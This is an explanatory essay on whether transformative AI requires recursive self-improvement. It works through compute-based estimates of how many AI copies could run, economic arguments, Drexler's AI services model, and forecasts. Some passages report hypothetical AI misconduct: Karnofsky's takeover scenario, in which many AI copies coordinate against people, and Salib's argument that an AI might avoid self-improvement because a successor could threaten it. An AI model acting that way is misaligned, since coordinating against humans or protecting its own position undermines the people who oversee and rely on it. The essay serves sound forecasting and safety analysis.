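People who agree on what has happened so far may still disagree about what comes next. thezvi sees no clear bottleneck and thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The survey asked about a different event, and its answers may be out of date because it came before the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. The forecasters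 disagree mainly about whether AI will learn to choose research directions as well as it now carries them out, and whether there will be enough computing power to test what it proposes.

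## Whether transformative AI requires recursive self-improvement

An AI that cannot build its own successor might still be able to do most office work, and a company might run millions of copies of it. The argument that transformative AI does not require recursive self-improvement has four premises:

1. People can design AI systems that match human workers at most economically important tasks.
2. The owners of such a system can copy it and run the copies cheaply.
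3. Enough of this labour would transform the economy or shift the balance of power.
4. None of this requires AI to improve the methods for building AI.

The argument needs systems about as good as ordinary skilled workers, so it doesn't depend on whether AI can beat champions or elite forecasters.

### Karnofsky's argument from copies

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* applies this argument to AI takeover. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had worried about a superintelligence that improves itself, manipulates people and invents weapons. Karnofsky thinks AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. He imagines a system that can do roughly anything a remote worker could do from a computer.

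Training such a system would take far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first one could immediately run a great many copies. Karnofsky adapts his figures from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing transformative AI might need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run about 300 million copies for one year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

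The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run each copy. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but he says using her central estimates throughout would give even more copies, because training would also take more computing.

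The copies could earn money to pay for hardware to run more copies. They could also find ways to use computing more efficiently, which Karnofsky notes could create a feedback loop. Such research comes close to recursive self-improvement, but the initial 300 million copies and the money they earn do not depend on it.

Karnofsky gets from a large workforce to a shift in power by assuming that the AI systems coordinate against people, and he leaves the question of why they would for later. If they don't coordinate, 300 million copies working for thousands of competing employers might transform the economy without taking power from anyone. The calculation is therefore better evidence of how large an AI workforce could be than of what it would do.

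### How many copies could a company run?

The same kind of calculation works for a single company. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁴ usable operations per second, for a total of 3 × 10¹⁹. Suppose also that its model uses 40 billion weights to produce each token, at about two operations per weight. At 50 tokens per second, one copy needs 4 × 10¹² operations per second, so the company can run at most

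(3 × 10¹⁹) / (4 × 10¹²) = 7.5 million copies.

This is an upper bound because it counts only arithmetic, and running the copies also takes memory. Copies on the same chip can share one set of weights, but each needs its own memory for the text it is working on. With 7.5 million copies, each chip would have to run 75. If a chip has 80 gigabytes free and each copy needs 10, only eight fit, and the total falls to 800,000. Moving data also takes time. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), warns that the speed of memory and of the links between chips can limit how much of a chip's computing power is usable.

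The calculation also leaves out cost. If a chip costs $2 an hour, all 100,000 cost about $1.75 billion a year. That comes to about $230 a year for each of 7.5 million copies, or $2,200 for each of 800,000. Both are far less than a salary, but one copy may not be able to replace one worker. If a job needs 100 copies to check one another's work before the result is reliable enough, it costs about $220,000 a year at the higher figure, more than most people earn. A model able to do most jobs might also be much larger than the one in this example, which would make each copy more expensive to run.

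However, Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a given AI task by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Today's abilities would therefore become very cheap even if the best models stopped improving. Employers might not see these savings if most useful work required ever larger models. In cyber-defence, for example, attackers and defenders may both respond to lower prices by using much more AI.

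### Would most of the value come from research or ordinary jobs?

AI company leaders often present scientific research as the main way AI will change the world. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that automating ordinary work matters more.

Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, or roughly a fifth, to private and public research and development (R&D), about half to more and better equipment for workers, and much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. American employers spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour, so an AI that can do ordinary jobs has a much larger market than one that can only do R&D.

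Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. If that held for large changes, ten times as much labour would multiply output by 10^0.6, or about four, even with the same buildings and machines. The larger economy could then build more of both. Erdil and Barnett think growth might eventually be at least ten times as fast as it is today, and call this a "general automation explosion".

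They are more sceptical that automating AI research alone would cause an explosion, because researchers need experiments as well as ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. One study estimated it at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *E* the number of experiments, with both starting at 1 and equally important. For an elasticity of 0.7, a standard formula gives research output as

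*R* = (½*L*^−0.43 + ½*E*^−0.43)^(−1/0.43).

If *E* stays at 1, *R* cannot exceed about 5, however many AI researchers a company adds. On this assumption, a shortage of experiments would soon limit a software-only explosion. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself.

The same reasoning applies to broad automation. If capital accounts for 40% of the economy and the manufacturing estimate applies throughout, ten times as much labour raises output about threefold instead of fourfold. Even unlimited labour could raise it only about 8.5-fold until people or machines built more capital. That would still be an enormous change, so the limit weakens the case for unending acceleration more than the case for transformative AI.

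*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to expect companies to automate AI research early. Researchers' salaries are high enough to justify expensive systems, the work is lightly regulated, and AI companies already have detailed records of how their staff do it. Research also requires less consistency than surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. The reply adds that automating research in AI, chip design and weapons could increase a country's power more than broad automation would, even if it added less to economic growth.

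Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate most routine jobs before research, because research takes more than reasoning. They judged that reasoning alone was enough for only 6 of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. That example is weak evidence about AI researchers, who rarely handle tissue samples or toxic materials. The two sides disagree about which jobs AI will automate first and which will matter most, but neither claims that AI must redesign itself before it can do ordinary work.

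### Comprehensive AI services

AI could also take over AI research without any system rewriting itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which AI advances as a growing collection of systems that perform particular tasks. Because developing AI is also a set of tasks, the collection can eventually include systems that develop new systems.

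A company that wants a better medical translator might use one AI system to select training texts, another to propose network designs and a third to look for errors in the results. People decide what to build and whether to release it. The project produces a new translator but leaves the tools unchanged. But if the project also produces a better training algorithm, developers can use it in the next version of every tool, and the next project goes faster.

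Drexler's model still involves recursive improvement, but of AI technology as a whole rather than of a self-modifying agent. His abstract describes the prospect of "recursive improvement of AI technologies in distributed systems", and one of his headings calls the automation of R&D the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described AI technology advancing "at AI speed" through many small steps. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* credits him with showing why recursive improvement of AI looks much more inevitable than recursive self-improvement.

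If recursive self-improvement means that AI improves the methods for building AI and gets better at doing so, Drexler's AI services would qualify once AI did most of the development. Removing the self-modifying agent matters more for safety than for whether the services meet this definition. Drexler argues that people could guide and monitor the work from outside the main research loop without slowing it down.

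His model still gives some support to the claim that transformative AI doesn't need recursive self-improvement. The model doesn't require AI-development services to come first, so services for accounting, translation and design could automate much of the economy while people still did most AI research.

In a later article, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not expected. The fit is partial because one language model now does many jobs that his model divides among specialised services. But when Claude writes code for training its successor, its own weights don't change. This is much closer to Drexler's model than to a seed AI rewriting itself.

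### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues consider what might happen after AI reaches human level. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system roughly as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They imagine it beating, for example, tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

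They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and progress could occur on several at once.

| Route | What would make AI more capable | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing, larger models and more data | How much ability each increase would add |
| New paradigms | New kinds of architecture or training | When such discoveries will come and what they will require |
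| Collectives | Many AI systems that coordinate or trade with one another | How large groups of AI systems behave |
| Recursive improvement | AI that speeds up its own development | Whether the process would explode, fade out or do something in between |

Karnofsky's copies resemble the scaling and collective routes to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than today's, would together amount to superintelligence. They think the harder question is whether computing power could keep growing long enough.

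Recursive improvement is one of four routes, but it is defined very broadly. The definition includes AI that designs better AI, AI that produces useful data for later systems, groups of AI systems that become more efficient by specialising, and even AlphaZero's self-play. On this definition, transformative AI may well need recursive improvement, since language models already learn from their own attempts at problems. The narrower definition excludes learning within a fixed method like AlphaZero's, so in principle AI could follow the other routes without recursion. People could also discover a new paradigm themselves, as they did with the transformer.

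The argument about transformative AI holds even if none of these routes leads to superintelligence. A system that meets the definition of AGI and is cheap to run might be transformative.

### Continual learning and other missing abilities

The premise that people can design systems able to do most jobs is uncertain because nobody has built one. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI researchers broadly agree that current methods will not reach AGI without additions. One missing ability is continual learning. A new accountant learns which clients make mistakes and which problems deserve attention, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. The model can consult notes from earlier jobs, but this doesn't necessarily make it better at the work.

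Many researchers are trying to give AI systems continual learning, larger working memories and more reliable decision-making. People have overcome similar limits before, so these gaps are not evidence that AI is needed to close them. There may also be other gaps, some of which may become apparent only when people use AI to do whole jobs.

In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil expected remote work to be fully automated in about 30 years, while his colleague Tamay Besiroglu was somewhat more optimistic. According to a listing for the episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they doubted that an intelligence explosion was plausible but expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. Their forecast may now look too slow, but expecting transformative AI to take decades is consistent with believing that it doesn't require recursive self-improvement.

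Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, suggests a deeper limit, which the paper calls the abstraction barrier. AI that learns mainly from human writing may be able to combine human concepts but not form new ones. A language model trained on a vast amount of text that included only pre-Newtonian science seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, this barrier would limit AI scientists far more than AI accountants, who mostly apply existing concepts. It would therefore be a greater obstacle to superintelligence than to the automation of ordinary work.

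### Slow adoption and physical limits

Businesses might also be slow to adopt AI that can do the work. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that even AGI will be a "normal technology", an idea they associate with Narayanan and Kapoor. AGI's effects would then be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and society would have time to adapt.

Slow adoption alone does not rule out transformative AI. The industrial revolution took generations, so AI could have a comparable effect even if it took 50 years to spread through the economy. The more serious objection is that the total effect might remain modest, because AI would do parts of many jobs and people would still have to do the rest.

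Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many economic models predict growth of 20% a year or more if machines can do every task, which would double the economy in less than four years. Most economists who study AI do not consider recursive self-improvement. But it is hard for machines to take over every task. If the law requires a human judge for every trial, for example, cheap AI lawyers may only lengthen the queue for trial.

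Physical work is another limit. A drug trial that has to follow patients for two years can't finish sooner, however many copies of an AI are available to analyse the results. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI researchers would also have to wait for experiments and for factories to make better chips. Cheap office labour could therefore have a large effect on software and finance long before it had much effect on construction or medicine.

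A recursively improved AI would face the same limits from courts, patients and factories. It might find ways around some of them, for example by inventing better robots, but someone would still have to build the robots. Slow adoption and physical bottlenecks are therefore more a reason to expect any AI-driven transformation to be slower than a reason to think it requires recursive self-improvement.

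### Would human researchers take too long?

Recursive self-improvement could be necessary in practice if human researchers without AI help would need centuries to build transformative AI, or would run out of ideas first. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, currently grows about tenfold a year. If transformative AI needs a thousand times more effective compute than today, reaching that level would take three years at the current rate.

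Suppose progress slows because ideas get harder to find. If effective compute grows by one power of ten in the first year, and each later year adds 20% fewer powers of ten than the one before, it still reaches the target in just over four years. If each year adds 40% fewer, effective compute levels off at about 300 times today's, below the target. Whether people need AI's help to get there therefore depends on how far away transformative AI is and how quickly research gets harder, and neither is known.

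AI could make up for a shortage of researchers. By one estimate, maintaining Moore's law, the regular increase in the power of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but Genewein and colleagues think a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more.

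AI that doubled the speed of research under human direction could bring transformative AI within reach without recursive self-improvement, because each new system would not have to be better at research than the last. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that current trends in computing, investment, data and energy will continue until 2030. It treats the automation of research as something that might disrupt those trends, not as a requirement for them. Rapid progress may therefore continue for several more years without recursive self-improvement, though nobody knows whether that would be enough to produce transformative AI.

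### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad (2024) argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, using evidence that research gets harder over time. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Such an increase would require intelligence to grow extremely fast and to keep doing so. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in about 18 months. Thorstad notes that even if it doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years.

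He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Rapid growth can also end before it reaches the extrapolated level. A model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion.

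These are good reasons to demand strong evidence for an explosion, but they do little to weaken the argument from copies. That argument only requires AI to reach roughly the human level once, after which the number of copies could grow a thousandfold without any of them becoming more intelligent. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He also distinguishes the hypothesis he rejects from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

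Diminishing returns could still undermine the argument by stopping people from reaching human-level AI, or by slowing improvements in hardware so much that copies remain expensive. Thorstad cites forecasters who think Moore's law has already ended or will end this decade. If they are right, the estimate of a fourfold fall in costs each year may be too optimistic. But if diminishing returns did stop progress short of human-level AI, they would affect recursive self-improvement too.

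### "Not necessary" is different from "unlikely to happen first"

If all four premises are true, transformative AI could arrive without recursive self-improvement, but recursive self-improvement might still come first. A company whose AI could do both accounting and AI research might use it for research first, and recursive self-improvement could then begin before AI had much effect on accountants. The premises are only about what is possible, and the order of events also depends on prices, regulation and what companies decide to do.

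Forecasts differ on whether automated AI research or broad automation will come first. The Effective Altruism Forum reply says that automated AI research will more likely than not be "the main game", with broad automation a result of it. Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to come first. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic considers the most likely future to be one in which AI keeps accelerating software engineering while people remain in control of research.

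Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive depend partly on whether recursion is necessary. Suppose there is a 40% chance that recursive self-improvement leads to transformative AI by 2035, and a 30% chance that AI gets there by then without it. If recursion were necessary, the overall chance could not exceed 40%. If either route is enough and the two are independent, the overall chance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%. But both routes depend on computing and investment, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the overall chance would probably be between 40% and 58%. So even if recursive self-improvement is very hard, that alone doesn't show that transformative AI is far away.

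The speed of change depends on whether AI first automates jobs across the economy or AI research itself. Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of job losses before AI greatly accelerates economic growth or science, which would give the public and governments clear warning. If companies automate AI research first, the largest gains in ability could happen inside a few laboratories while most workplaces change little.

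A law that restricted only self-improving AI would not address the dangers of a large AI workforce. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI might have reason not to improve itself, because the improved version could pursue different goals and threaten the original, the same problem people face when they build AI more capable than themselves. Salib uses words like "reason" and "want" metaphorically, for systems that act as if they had such mental states. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than many people assume. Systems that never improve themselves could still hack, deceive people or help someone make biological weapons, and Salib wants regulators to pay more attention to these risks.

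If recursive self-improvement comes first, the time available for precautions becomes more important. Suppose a safety evaluation takes three months. If a company releases a new model every year, the results apply to the current model for nine months. If AI research speeds up until the company releases one every two months, each evaluation ends after the next model is in use.
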